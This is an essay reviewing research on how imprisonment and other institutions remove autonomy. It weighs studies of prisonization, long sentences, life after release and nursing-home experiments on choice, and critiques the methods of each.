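In *The Society of Captives* (1958), a study of a maximum-security prison in New Jersey in the 1950s, the Princeton sociologist Gresham Sykes asked what made prison painful once it no longer involved physical torment. He named five deprivations, which he called the pains of imprisonment. A later chapter, *Pains of Imprisonment* (Sykes, 1996), describes the loss of liberty as double, because a man is confined both to the prison and within it, away from his family, his friends and most of what interested him. He also loses goods and services, since the prison meets his basic needs but leaves him few possessions and little choice. Sykes thought this damaged a man's personality in a culture that judges people by what they own. His other losses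 include relationships with women and, because he lives among other offenders, his security.

The remaining pain is the loss of autonomy. A University of Leicester summary of Sykes's argument describes it as the denial of choices about when to eat, when to sleep and what work to do. Prisoners saw many of the rules as pointless displays of authority, and staff made this worse by deliberately withholding information and refusing to explain their decisions. Sykes argued that petty rules and unexplained refusals put a grown man back in the position of a child, who depends on adults and must accept "because I say so" as an answer. This threatened his idea of himself as an adult.

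A prisoner who doesn't know why the governor has refused his transfer can't easily challenge the refusal, apply again or plan around it. Withholding information therefore affects self-direction as well as routine choice, as it did for Goffman's tuberculosis patients.

*Gorillas… and Real Hemen*, a review of Sykes's book in Dissent, concluded that a prisoner who is adequately fed and housed is still deprived. Sykes's work supports this as a description of what prisoners complained about, but it doesn't measure how much each of the five pains contributed, because the men suffered them all together. The men he describes also resented having no choice, which suggests they still wanted to decide for themselves, whereas Barton's patients had stopped minding.

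### Wheeler's U-shaped curve

Stanton Wheeler made the first well-known attempt to measure prisonization. He drew a random sample of 295 from about 750 prisoners aged 16 to 30 in an American state reformatory, and 237 took part. Each read five short stories about conflicts in prison and said whether he approved of what a character did. For example, an officer reports a prisoner for a minor offence, and another prisoner defends the officer as fair. Wheeler used situations on which the staff largely agreed, then scored each prisoner by how closely his answers matched theirs. He counted low agreement with the staff as prisonization.

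He next divided the men by how far they had got in their sentences. The results, as Olaussen reproduces them, were:

| Stage of sentence | High agreement with staff | Medium | Low | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served less than 6 months | 47% | 44% | 9% | 77 |
| In between | 21% | 65% | 14% | 94 |
| Less than 6 months left | 43% | 33% | 25% | 40 |

High agreement fell by more than half in mid-sentence and had almost recovered before release, so the curve is U-shaped. Wheeler's explanation was that a man in the middle of his sentence is furthest from the outside world and cares most about what other prisoners think. As release approaches, he begins to care more about the opinions of the people he will soon live among, which sociologists call anticipatory socialization.

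The low-agreement column shows a different pattern, with the proportion of men most opposed to the staff rising throughout. The men near release were therefore more divided than the newcomers. However, the rise was only from about seven men in the first group to ten in the last.

Wheeler questioned each man only once, so the men near release were different people from the newcomers, and the curve could have appeared even if nobody had changed. Suppose a prison admits equal numbers of men with two-year and ten-year sentences, and half of the two-year men and a fifth of the ten-year men agree with the staff throughout their sentences. Newcomers and men about to leave are both an even mix of the two kinds, so 35 per cent of each group agree with the staff. But a two-year man spends one year in the middle stage, while a ten-year man spends nine. Nine out of ten men in the middle stage are therefore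 ten-year men, and only 23 per cent of all the men in that stage agree with the staff. Agreement then follows a U-shaped curve solely because the men's sentences differ in length.

Wheeler knew this and said that answering his question required repeated interviews with the same men. Olaussen complains that Norwegian textbooks presented the curve for decades without his warning.

Other researchers have had mixed success in finding the curve. Garabedian and Glaser both reported it in the early 1960s, also from single surveys. Atchley and McCabe (1968) closely repeated Wheeler's analysis with 426 prisoners of similar age, and found neither the curve nor any steady increase in opposition to the staff with time served. Leger (1978), in *Socialization Patterns and Social Roles*, surveyed 364 men in a medium-security prison in the American Midwest. Agreement with staff norms was 33 per cent in the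 early stage, 25 per cent in the middle and 35 per cent in the late one. He called the overall pattern strong support for Wheeler, but only 29 men were in the late stage and the differences could easily have arisen by chance (chi-squared was 2.30, and significance at the 5 per cent level required 5.99).

In *The Experience of Imprisonment*, a review of American prisons, the National Research Council (2014) warned that seemingly inconsistent results may come from prisons with very different conditions. That could explain why only some researchers found the curve, but the curve would then not be a general feature of imprisonment.

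### Deprivation and importation

Sykes thought that the pains of imprisonment explained the prisoners' code as well as their unhappiness. If prisoners stand by one another, share what they have and don't inform, life becomes safer and less humiliating for everyone. According to this deprivation explanation, the code persists because it helps, and new prisoners adopt it because they suffer the same pains. The explanation accounts for the similar codes that researchers found in many American prisons with different inmates, and it predicts that harsher prisons will have more hostile prisoners.

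Irwin and Cressey replied in 1962 that prisoners bring norms with them. Many had been in institutions since childhood and already followed a thieves' code outside prison, which called for loyalty to friends and contempt for informers. This importation explanation accounts well for differences between prisoners who live under the same regime, which deprivation alone can't do.

Wheeler's later research gave importation its most striking support. In 1961 he collected data at Botsfengslet, an Oslo prison that he considered very similar to the one Sykes had studied. The Norwegian prisoners suffered the usual deprivations but had almost no inmate code, little slang, few fights and no organized opposition to the staff. Wheeler thought the most plausible reason was that Norway had no violent criminal subculture for them to bring in. But their sentences averaged little more than a year, and they spent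 much more time alone in their cells. Forty-three per cent had made no friend in the prison, against about 10 per cent in comparable American ones. This isolation would have made it harder for them to build a shared culture, whatever deprivations they suffered.

Cline, working with Wheeler, compared 15 Nordic prisons and found that those with tighter restrictions on social contact had fewer hostile prisoners (a correlation of −0.36, or −0.76 without one unusual Finnish institution). Hostility was also more common where prisoners had more contact with the outside world, the opposite of what Clemmer expected. Cline suggested that men who could still see ordinary life judged the prison against it. If he was right, prisoners in a fairly open prison may resent its remaining restrictions more, and low hostility in a closed prison does not show that its restrictions are harmless.

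*Criminal Maturity, Prison Roles and Normative Alienation* (Gruninger, 1975) was the largest direct comparison. Gruninger used questionnaires from 1,310 men in 25 prisons in the United States, Mexico, Spain, Germany and Great Britain. He classified the men by their age at first arrest and number of earlier sentences, and the prisons by whether they emphasized treatment or custody. The figures are the percentage of men who resolved hypothetical prison conflicts in ways hostile to the staff.

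| Criminal background | Treatment prisons | Custody prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 74% | 59% |
| Habitual | 40% | 54% |
| Occasional | 47% | 51% |
| First offender | 31% | 28% |
| All | 41% | 40% |

Overall, the type of prison made no difference. Background mattered much more, with hostility about twice as common among professional criminals as among first offenders. Stricter conditions affected groups differently. Among habitual offenders, 45 per cent of those in minimum security were hostile to the staff, compared with 57 per cent in maximum security. Among first offenders, hostility was less common in maximum security, at 22 per cent compared with 35 per cent in minimum security. An average over all prisoners hides both effects. This fits Johnson and Rhodes's suggestion that the same conditions affect people differently depending on what they bring with them.

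Gruninger's measure of background consists largely of previous time in custody. He found that 29 per cent of first offenders were hostile to the staff, compared with 50 per cent of men on their third return and 63 per cent on their fifth. Importation would explain this if hostile men were more likely to return, but earlier prisons may have made them hostile, as Gruninger acknowledged. The survey cannot separate these explanations, so it can show that the present prison matters less than a man's past, but not that prison has little effect.

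Street and colleagues, by contrast, found in 1966 that conditions in four juvenile institutions did account for the responses of the young people there. Akers, Hayner and Gruninger himself reported in 1977, apparently from the same five-country survey, that prisoners in less restrictive, treatment-oriented regimes were less prisonized. *Prisonization in the Inmate Contraculture* (Thomas and Foster, 1972) tested both explanations, prison conditions and importation, on 276 men in one maximum-security prison, and its results are usually counted in favour of importation. *Theoretical Perspectives on Prisonization* (Thomas, 1977) compared the two directly, and later reviewers cite it for the view that both are needed. In 1978 Thomas and two colleagues wrote that anyone still arguing for only one was "debating a dead issue".

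The treatment and custody prisons Gruninger compared differed in architecture, work, training, staff and visits, but men in both kinds had lost control over where they lived and most of what they did. His comparison therefore can't show the effect of that loss, and neither can Wing and Brown's comparison of hospitals.

### Following the same people in and out of custody

Olaussen's title calls prisonization an unconfirmed "iron law" of life behind the walls. He argues that Norwegian criminologists taught for a generation that prisoners become more criminal by learning the prison's norms, and that they left out the studies that found otherwise. Besides Wheeler's evidence, they relied most on Ulla Bondeson's survey of 965 people in 13 Swedish institutions. She questioned the same prisoners twice, in June and August 1970, and found no significant change among adults in criminal attitudes or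 in solidarity with other prisoners. But two months is too short to test a process that Clemmer expected to take more than a year. Olaussen says a proper test would require questioning the same people just after admission, in mid-sentence and just before release, and he knew of no study that had done this.

Clark's master's thesis at the University of Colorado, *Rethinking Prisonization* (2018), comes closer than Bondeson. She used a study of young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom courts had found guilty of serious offences between the ages of 14 and 17. Researchers interviewed them repeatedly for seven years. Her analysis covers 1,035 of them from the age of 18, with 7,768 observations over as many as four spells in jail or prison. She compared each person's answers in custody with their answers outside.

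Clark used three measures: moral disengagement, or readiness to excuse harmful acts, scored from 1 to 3; the share of a person's friends who broke the law; and how legitimate the person thought the justice system was, scored from 1 to 4. After she controlled for arrests, gang membership and the passing of time, moral disengagement was 0.018 points higher in custody, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Belief in the system's legitimacy was 0.075 points lower, about an eighth of a standard deviation. She found no detectable overall difference in the share of lawbreaking friends.

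The changes accumulated, however. Belief in the system's legitimacy fell during each of the four spells in prison and recovered significantly after only one of them. By the fourth, it was 0.293 points, or half a standard deviation, lower than before the first. The deprivation model predicts that attitudes will recover on release, when the pains of imprisonment stop, and the importation model predicts that they will not change. Clark proposed a "durability" model, in which each spell hardens attitudes and the change persists after release. Her results fit this model best for legitimacy and only partly for the other two measures.

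Even this design leaves some doubt about the cause. It controls for fixed differences between people but not for changes in their lives, and a young man whose life is going wrong may fall in with worse friends and be arrested in the same year. Baseline data are also limited, because only 138 of the 1,035 were observed as adults before their first time in custody. And someone who thinks less of the courts after they have locked him up four times may have formed that opinion from his own experience rather than from other prisoners.

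The evidence supports Olaussen's main complaint, since nobody has shown that prisoners generally absorb a criminal culture in proportion to their time inside. Clark's results suggest that custody changes some attitudes, though usually by a small amount each time. Olaussen also wants Norwegian courses to stop presenting Sykes's pains of imprisonment and Goffman's mortification as credible accounts of what prisoners in Norway suffer. The surveys don't justify that, because they tested whether the pains produce a hostile code, and a prisoner can find it degrading to have no say in his own life without adopting one.

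### Adopted norms and lost initiative

Nearly all these questionnaires measured whether prisoners sided with the staff or with other prisoners, not whether they could still run their own lives. Loyalty to other prisoners may even go with more self-direction. A prisoner who refuses to inform and looks after his friends has kept a good deal of initiative, yet he scores as highly prisonized. A man who has spent twenty years doing as he is told, likes the officers and can't imagine living anywhere else would probably agree with the staff about every one of Wheeler's stories, so he could score among the least prisonized even if he were the most institutionalized man in the prison.

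The survey answers may not even be a good guide to the norms prisoners hold. About 40 per cent of the men Gruninger surveyed gave answers hostile to the staff, but 75 per cent thought that other prisoners would. Balvig found the same kind of misunderstanding in Danish prisons, and concluded that prisoners often act on rules they wrongly believe the others support. A man who keeps his distance from the officers for this reason is using some judgement, because he is adapting to what he thinks other prisoners expect.

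The universal influences are the part of Clemmer's account closest to lost self-direction, especially the expectation that the prison will provide. Later surveys mostly left them out, perhaps because he had said they affected everyone and questionnaires are designed to find differences between prisoners. Wheeler suspected that even tough prisoners became anxious and lost confidence in themselves shortly before release, much as Goffman had noticed in a mental hospital. Atchley and McCabe looked for a fall in self-esteem and found no support for this. Dread of release would not, in any case, show that a prisoner had lost the ability to plan for it.

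## Long sentences and life after release

Prisoners may dread release because they have lost the habit of deciding things for themselves, know little about the world outside, or fear that the authorities will send them back. Surveys of prisonization could not separate these reasons because they mostly measured loyalties. Research on people serving very long sentences covers more topics, including how dependent they become, how far they trust others and how they manage after release.

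Haney sorted the psychological effects of prison into seven adaptations. He regarded them as normal responses to abnormal conditions, harmful when they become extreme or persist after release. Hardly any prisoners notice the change as it happens. Haney was writing in 2001 about American prisons, which had grown rapidly for three decades. Many had become more dangerous and gave prisoners less to do. He described how each adaptation arises but did not measure its causes, so separating the effects of lost choice from those of danger depends on how convincing his descriptions are.

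### Haney's seven adaptations

The harm most clearly caused by lost choice is dependence on the prison's structure. Some prisoners come to rely on staff to make decisions for them and on the timetable to organize their day. Haney also described prisoners depending on surveillance and punishment to control themselves. A man who has stayed out of fights for fifteen years because an officer was always watching may find it hard to restrain himself when nobody is. Both kinds of dependence develop faster in people who enter prison very young, because they have little independent judgement to fall back on. Even a perfectly safe prison could produce the same dependence if its staff made every decision. Haney's remedy was to give prisoners "pockets of autonomy and personal initiative".

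He offers little direct evidence for this adaptation. He cites a 1975 study in which Levenson found that prisoners who had been inside longer, or had been sent to solitary confinement more often, were more likely to believe that "powerful others" controlled their world. That belief is accurate in a prison, so the finding shows that the prisoners understood their position, not that they had lost the ability to make decisions.

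Distrust and constant watchfulness come mainly from danger. In the Tennessee prison where many men avoided high-risk areas, almost three-quarters said they had been forced to "get tough" with another prisoner to avoid becoming a victim. Younger men were more likely than older men to protect themselves by aggression. Haney's remedy for distrust and watchfulness was a safe prison. If he was right, prisoners in a safe prison would become less suspicious even if they gained no say in how they lived.

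Danger also explains most of the emotional control that Haney described. Prisoners learn to wear a "prison mask" because others may exploit any sign of weakness, and some find that they can't take it off with their families. But Haney also linked this control to a lack of choice, because prisoners have so little say over their relationships inside that becoming attached to anyone is a risk. For example, a man may lose his closest friend overnight when the governor transfers one of them.

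Social withdrawal is harder to trace to one cause. Some prisoners make themselves inconspicuous for safety. Others, especially after many years, show a flatness that Haney compared to clinical depression, particularly when they also no longer start things on their own. He cited Jose-Kampfner's research on women serving long sentences, who cut themselves off from the outside world to cope. Their withdrawal was probably caused mainly by separation from their families. Danger, separation and lost choice can all make a prisoner withdraw, so withdrawal alone is poor evidence for any one of them.

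The prison's informal norms, such as answering every insult with force, protect prisoners who live among dangerous people. Haney thought idleness also drew men into the prisoners' culture, because many prisons offered so little work or education that there was no other culture to join. Lost choice probably contributes only indirectly, because prisoners cannot look elsewhere for better company or occupation.

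Loss of choice plays a larger part in lowered self-worth. Prisoners may live in a cell about the size of a king-size bed, with no control over who shares it. Some feel treated like children, and a few come to believe they deserve nothing better. As with the indignities Goffman described, respectful staff and decent rooms might prevent some of this damage without letting prisoners make any more of their own decisions.

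The last adaptation is a traumatic reaction to prison itself. Many prisoners were abused or neglected as children, and Haney thought that violence, threats and indifference in prison could revive the effects. He also listed rigid discipline as a trigger, so the loss of control may add to the trauma of someone who grew up under a violent parent. Without the violence, a strict timetable seems unlikely to traumatize many people.

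### Whether the harm lasts

Haney reported a consensus that most people who serve time in the best-run prisons leave with little or no permanent, diagnosable mental disorder. Harsher and more dangerous confinement harms more people, and harms them more deeply. Even a well-run prison decides where a person lives and for how long, so the consensus suggests that losing those choices does not by itself commonly cause lasting mental illness.

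In a 1990 review, the Canadian psychologists Bonta and Gendreau questioned whether the pains of imprisonment generally cause psychological harm. Haney disagreed and collected the points they had conceded, including studies in which long-term prisoners became more hostile, more introverted and more dependent on staff for direction. These prisoners also had more trouble with family relationships and preferred to cope alone rather than ask for help. Haney's selection is not a fair summary of a review he opposed, but it does show that prisoners can become more dependent without developing a mental disorder.

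Zamble and Porporino, who followed Canadian prisoners through their sentences, are associated with the idea of a "behavioral deep freeze". On this view, prison suspends a person's usual behavior, including the behavior that got him into trouble, and it returns when he leaves. Zamble wrote in 1992 that the start of a sentence causes considerable distress, which slowly lessens because prison life is so constant. Following the same people over time gives better evidence of such a change than single surveys like Wheeler's.

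If prison only freezes people, long-term prisoners have a different problem from Barton's patients. A man who goes in at 20 and comes out at 45 with his judgement intact still has only a 20-year-old's experience of rent, work, marriage and bringing up children. Prison has kept him from developing an ability rather than destroying one he had, though an employer or a wife may see little difference. The deep freeze is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that prison causes lasting disorder than to doubt that years without making decisions leave people unprepared to make them.

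Haney also warned that these effects may appear late. Someone who returns to a well-organized household may seem to manage because other people provide the structure the prison once did. His difficulties may show only when something unexpected happens and nobody else deals with it, so an assessment soon after release could easily miss them.

### Men given life sentences when young

The largest survey of the problems of long imprisonment is *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hulley, Crewe and Wright, 2015). In 2013 and 2014 the researchers surveyed 294 men in 16 English prisons. All had received life sentences at age 25 or younger, with a minimum term (the "tariff") of at least 15 years before they could be considered for release. The researchers also interviewed 126 men at length.

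The questionnaire listed 39 problems. Each man rated how often he had each problem and how hard it was to deal with, both from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. A problem that a man never had scored 0, and the highest possible score was 25.

Missing somebody was the most severe problem, followed by worrying about people outside and losing the best years of one's life. Having to follow other people's rules and orders ranked fourth, and feeling that one's life was being wasted ranked fifth. Fear for personal safety ranked 36th, and only worries about mental health, anger with the world and suicidal feelings scored lower.

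Three earlier surveys, of between 18 and 49 men each, used an older version of the questionnaire, which Richards devised in 1978. Men in those surveys also ranked missing people and wasting their lives among the worst problems, but the older list had no item about following orders or lacking control, so nearly forty years of comparisons left out lost autonomy. Hulley and colleagues added items on both after men raised such concerns in the first interviews.

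Rules and orders ranked high, which suggests that losing routine choices remains a serious complaint even among men who are not especially afraid. But the scoring gives more weight to problems that occur every day, as orders do. The men rated "feeling that you have no control over your life" as less severe at every stage of the sentence, although it sounds like the greater loss. They may have felt the loss of self-direction more as wasted years than as a lack of control.

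The low rank of safety does not fit well with Haney's emphasis on danger. The English prisons may have been safer than the American ones he described. The men's precautions may also have worked, or the men may have played down their fear. Researchers who used the earlier questionnaire suspected that men wanted to seem able to cope.

Hulley and colleagues then compared men at different stages of the minimum term. The "very early" group had served up to a sixth of it, the "early" group up to a third, the "middle" group up to two-thirds and the "late" group longer. The figures below are average severity scores for five of the problems.

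| Problem | Very early (58 men) | Early (100) | Middle (86) | Late (27) | Past minimum term (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Unfair length of sentence | 17.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Following other people's rules and orders | 16.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| No control over your life | 12.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Officers making life harder | 10.5 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 5.0 |

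Most problems were less severe among men who had served longer, but the two most directly about control, following orders and having no control over one's life, did not differ significantly between the stages. Men near the end of the minimum term minded the orders almost as much as newcomers did. This is evidence against the idea that long-term prisoners stop caring who decides for them, as Barton's patients seemed to. But the last two groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

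The researchers questioned each man once, and the groups differed in more than time served. In the very early group, 87 per cent said they were not guilty, compared with 30 per cent of those past the minimum term. The newcomers were also eight times as likely to be serving 20 years or more. The group past the minimum term was also selective, since others like them had already left. Hulley and colleagues planned to return to the prisoners every five years, which would show whether the same men's scores fall.

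If the problems really do ease, the men may be coping, or prison may have changed them. Earlier researchers favoured the first explanation. Sapsford, who published studies of life prisoners in 1978 and 1983, found that most regained some control over their life inside. A few even came to see the prison as a mere inconvenience, or as useful. *Experiencing long term imprisonment from young adulthood*, a summary of research on people given long sentences when young, similarly reports that those further into their sentences had found ways to manage their time and establish a sense of control. Most were highly compliant because they wanted to get out as soon as possible, not because they had become passive. They also thought they had matured, but knew that this maturity might be limited to prison.

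Hulley and colleagues argued that coping can do damage, because prisoners suffer less from missing people once they need others less. One interviewee said that long imprisonment made a man colder and more detached. Another had heard from friends that he was no longer himself, and no longer wanted to be around people. If so, a lower score for loneliness or loss could be a bad sign.

Both explanations predict the same falling scores, so the survey can't show which is right. The interviews support the second, though they depend on men's own accounts of how they used to be. Even if the second explanation is correct, the damage was mostly coldness, distrust and detachment, which danger and separation explain better than lost choice does. Hulley and colleagues said that they did not mean psychological dependence on the institution. Prison Reform Trust's *New report reveals why hope and meaning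 are vital* (2025) draws on 123 people serving long sentences. It describes "dead time" and a loss of belief that one matters, which is nearer to the older meaning of institutionalization.

### A syndrome after release

Some researchers and campaigners think long imprisonment causes a recognizable disorder. According to GBH's *Why people leave prison more broken than when they entered* (2023), the addiction specialist Terence Gorski coined the term "post-incarceration syndrome" in 2001 for a mixture of trauma, institutionalization, antisocial traits, sensory deprivation and substance use. The American Psychiatric Association did not recognize the syndrome.

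Liem and Kunst (2013), in *Is there a recognizable post-incarceration syndrome among released "lifers"?*, tested the idea by interviewing 25 people who had served an average of 19 years of a life sentence. Liem and Kunst described symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder together with three other groups of symptoms: "institutionalized personality traits" (distrust, difficulty with relationships and hampered decision-making), disorientation in space and in company, and a feeling of not belonging. They concluded that the syndrome was a distinct subtype of post-traumatic stress disorder.

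The interviews are good evidence that these difficulties occur together in some people, but they don't show how common they are. There was no comparison group of people who had committed similar offences and served short sentences, so some of the symptoms may have come from the crime or from earlier life. The syndrome also combines effects that probably have different causes. Years without making decisions would likely hamper decision-making, while years among dangerous people would likely cause distrust. Giving both the same diagnosis therefore does little to identify which prison conditions to change.

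*Post-Release Success among Paroled Lifers* (2014) is based on interviews with 64 men from the Boston area who had served life sentences for homicide. Twenty-eight were living outside and 36 were back in prison for a new crime or a parole violation. Marriage, family and work often help people stay out of trouble after short sentences, but these men gave them little credit. Many of their parents had died, and their children had grown up. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that he can manage situations and succeed at what he tries, seemed to matter most.

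The result gives some support to the view that a sense of control matters, since it separates men who stayed out from men who went back. But the interviews took place after the men had succeeded or failed. Nine years of freedom give a man good reason to believe in his own abilities, and a return to prison gives him good reason to doubt them, so success could have produced the belief. Researchers would need to measure self-efficacy before release to know how far it predicts what happens next. Leiden University's *Life after a life sentence* (2016) reports that Marieke Liem, in a book on released life prisoners, recommended giving prisoners some control over their own lives while they are still inside.

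### Ordinary decisions outside

Two recent interview studies describe daily life after release in more detail. For *Learning life all over again*, Budd and Pearce (2026) interviewed 33 people who had served between 20 and 43 years and had been home for between three months and three and a half years. The study was for the Sentencing Project, an American organization that campaigns against mass imprisonment. On a scale from 0 to 10, 45 per cent rated their lives 7 or higher, which the researchers called "thriving", and 21 per cent rated them 4 or lower, which they called "suffering". In Britain, the Prison Reform Trust's *New report highlights significant barriers to reintegration faced by long-term prisoners* (2025) summarizes Ailie Rennie's interviews with 20 people who had left prison after long sentences.

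Budd and Pearce's participants mentioned technology more than any other difficulty. They struggled with payment cards, smartphones, and online forms for medical care. The Independent's *Indeterminate and long-term prisoners are dogged by stigma* reports that one woman in the British study, who had served a life sentence, had never seen a smartphone and did not know what an app was. These people could not make some everyday choices because they didn't know how things worked. This resembles Goffman's disculturation, and teaching should correct much of it. Russell Webster's *Barriers to reintegration faced by people released from long prison sentences* (2025), a fuller account of Rennie's findings, reports that the barriers eased for many people as they learned to use technology and found a home and work.

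Other obstacles had more to do with poverty and stigma. Fifteen of the 33 Americans received no money from the prison on release, and the rest got between 32 and 200 dollars. One man from New York had been home for five months and was still waiting for his birth certificate, without which he could not get a Social Security card, a bank account or most jobs. He knew exactly what he wanted to do and in what order. A British woman found it "crushing" to disclose her conviction each time someone asked. Neither had trouble making decisions, but a researcher who recorded only that they were unemployed might have thought them passive.

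Supervision takes away choices directly. When interviewed, 85 per cent of the Americans were on parole or under similar supervision, and one 62-year-old was due to stay on parole until age 102. Several needed permission to leave their state. One missed a lot of work travel because the probation officer required 30 days' notice, and another's officer refused trips to see family. In Britain, Rennie's interviewees felt infantilized by having to ask permission for everyday activities. One man feared that even forgetting to report his new car's registration could send him back to prison. He told The Independent that he had some freedom to choose, "but ultimately, you know yourself that you're not free".

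These restrictions are a continuing loss of choice rather than an after-effect of prison, and they apply to people who have homes, families and sometimes good jobs. For some of Rennie's interviewees, life got harder with time, partly because they still had to attend probation after almost a decade outside. If their only problem had been lack of practice in making decisions, one would expect them to have improved. The threat of recall was also an obvious cause of their anxiety, so we can't infer from it how they would have felt about a supervisor who gave orders but could never send them back.

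Evidence of trouble with decision-making itself is much scarcer. Some of the best comes from wrongly convicted people, because they have no parole conditions once their convictions are overturned and many had no criminal way of life to return to. *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences*, a review, describes several relevant studies. Denov and Campbell's participants felt panic and self-consciousness over everyday tasks after release. Grounds found that people struggled with ordinary tasks in the first weeks and were too ashamed to ask for help. Many lacked a sense of direction, and some felt they were still the age they had been when they went to prison. Konvisser's participants often took on too much as they tried to move on.

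These difficulties are roughly what one would expect from lost choice. Trouble with ordinary tasks suggests a lack of practice in routine choice and may pass quickly. A missing sense of direction is a problem of self-direction and could last longer. But wrongful conviction is itself a severe injury that can leave people anxious for reasons unrelated to lost choice. People who could not find a direction had also lost careers, and often marriages, to which they might have returned.

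Panic outside can also come from a fear of crowds and of other people's attention. In *Beliefs about mental health in incarcerated males*, prisoners on temporary leave described sweating, trembling, feeling that everyone was watching them, and feeling trapped where they could not get away. A man could feel this fear even on a shopping trip that someone else had fully planned.

In *Mental and Physical Health Problems as Conditions of Ex-Prisoner Re-Entry*, therapists who work with former prisoners describe people who learned to be passive under constant supervision, are helpless when they leave, and sometimes begin to miss prison. One therapist called this "the prison sickness" and compared it to addiction. Therapists mostly meet people who are struggling to cope, so their accounts are better evidence that such cases exist than of how common they are.

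Budd and Pearce's participants give a different impression. They said it would have helped to have identity documents, money, housing, job training and practice with technology and social situations. Many had shown considerable initiative in prison. Staff had put 81 per cent on long waiting lists for courses or kept them out altogether because their sentences were too long, and some responded by joining or running classes with other prisoners. A woman in Louisiana argued with prison managers until they let her study, and earned a school-leaving certificate. She kept her first week after release free of plans because she thought she would collapse if she started everything at once.

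This suggests that decades in prison do not generally destroy people's ability to set their own aims. But the participants may have been unusually capable. Many said they had received far more support than most people leaving prison, and someone who could no longer organize a day would be less likely to arrange an interview. Interviewers also asked more about preparation, support and parole than about how participants made decisions.

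The case of "Karl Williams", a pseudonym, shows how hard it can be to judge a person's decisions apart from his options. He was born in Jamaica, grew up in New York and had served 28 years of a 67-and-a-half-year sentence when officials offered him release if he accepted deportation to Jamaica. He had five days to answer. If he refused, he might get out in 2031. He asked other prisoners for advice and accepted. In Jamaica, he did not know how to use a phone or where his relatives were. He was able to make a major decision quickly, but he had spent years planning for release in New York, and those plans were useless in a country someone else had chosen.

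Prisoners may also be reluctant to leave because of the conditions they expect on release. Rennie and Crewe (2023), in *'Tightness', autonomy and release*, studied how men serving mandatory life sentences in England and Wales thought about the lifelong licence that would follow. Some feared such tight control outside that they retreated from the idea of release altogether. A governor might mistake such a man for someone who can no longer live without the prison's rules, when he is put off by the rules he would face outside.

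## Experiments and tests on giving or withholding choice

Experimenters can give some residents of an institution more choice than others and compare them afterwards. This comes closer to showing the effect of choice than interviewing a man after twenty years in prison, because the interviewer can't know how he would have turned out with more say over his days. The best-known experiment of this kind took place in an American nursing home. The residents were old and often frail, but they were not there because of psychosis or crime, which make evidence from asylums and prisons hard to interpret.

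### Plants and film nights

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that old people in institutions were debilitated partly because they lived in "a virtually decision-free environment", and that some of the damage might be reversible. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their test of this idea on 91 residents of a home in Connecticut.

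The home's administrator called a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, the administrator told the residents that they were responsible for themselves, that they should decide how to arrange their rooms, where to see visitors and how to spend their time, and that they should speak up if they wanted something changed. Each could choose a plant to look after and which of two nights to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed how much the staff wanted to do for the residents. These residents also got a plant each, but the nurses watered the plants, and the staff told the residents which night to see the film.

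Interviewers questioned the residents before the meetings and again three weeks after them, and nurses who did not know the purpose of the experiment rated them. The nurses judged that 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents had improved overall, while 71 per cent of those on the second floor had become more debilitated. Forty-eight per cent of the fourth-floor residents said they felt happier, compared with 25 per cent on the second floor. Ten people from the fourth floor and one from the second entered a competition the researchers ran to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

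These effects are very large for one talk, a plant and a film, so the design needs a close look. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individuals, to the two conditions. They chose two floors with similar residents and picked at random which floor got which talk, but randomizing only two floors does little to balance other differences between them. A livelier head nurse on the fourth floor, or the illness of a popular resident on the second, could have produced the same results. Nurses rated only residents on their own floor, so differences between the two sets of nurses could also look like differences between residents. Fewer residents answered for themselves than the figure of 91 suggests. The World Database of Happiness entry on the experiment, *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

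Rodin and Langer went back eighteen months later and reported in 1977 that the benefits had lasted. Nurses still rated the surviving fourth-floor residents as more active and sociable. The experiment became famous for the difference in deaths. Seven of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30 per cent). Rodin and Langer at first reported this difference as highly significant, but they had miscalculated, and the journal published a correction in 1978. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap as wide about one time in eleven, which does not meet the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. Even that figure depends on treating the 91 residents as independent cases, though everyone on a floor shared the same nurses and infections.

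The correction is less widely known than the original claim. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) said that the plants and decisions had helped the residents live longer, and that nearly every introductory psychology course in the country taught the experiment. The deaths are better treated as a hint that should have been tested in more homes.

Even if the improvement on the fourth floor was real, something other than choice may have caused it. Watering a plant also gave residents something to do, which Wing and Brown would have expected to help by itself. In addition, one talk addressed residents as competent adults, while the other addressed them kindly as people in need of care. Goffman would have expected that difference in tone to matter even if nobody's range of choices had changed.

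Langer and Rodin's experiment hardly changed what most residents could do. People on both floors could already visit friends, move about and spend their days much as they liked, so the fourth-floor talk mainly reminded residents of freedoms they had. Baron and Rodin (1978), whose distinction Johnson and Rhodes take up, separated actual control, the ability to influence outcomes, from perceived control, the expectation of having that power. Langer and Rodin changed perceived control a good deal and actual control only slightly. If that was enough to make residents livelier, an institution could relieve some passivity by changing how its staff talk. This would not show that residents need power over the institution, since the administrator gave them none.

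### Visits that residents could arrange

Richard Schulz, another American psychologist, published a better-controlled experiment the same year. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups and sent undergraduates to visit three of them over two months. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when the visit would be. In the third, the student came unannounced. Schulz matched the amount of visiting across these three groups, so residents who could choose did not get more company. The fourth group had no visits.

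In Schulz's experiment, residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier, more active and more hopeful than those who had random visits or none. But residents who only knew when to expect the visitor did just as well, so Schulz detected no added benefit from being able to control the visits.

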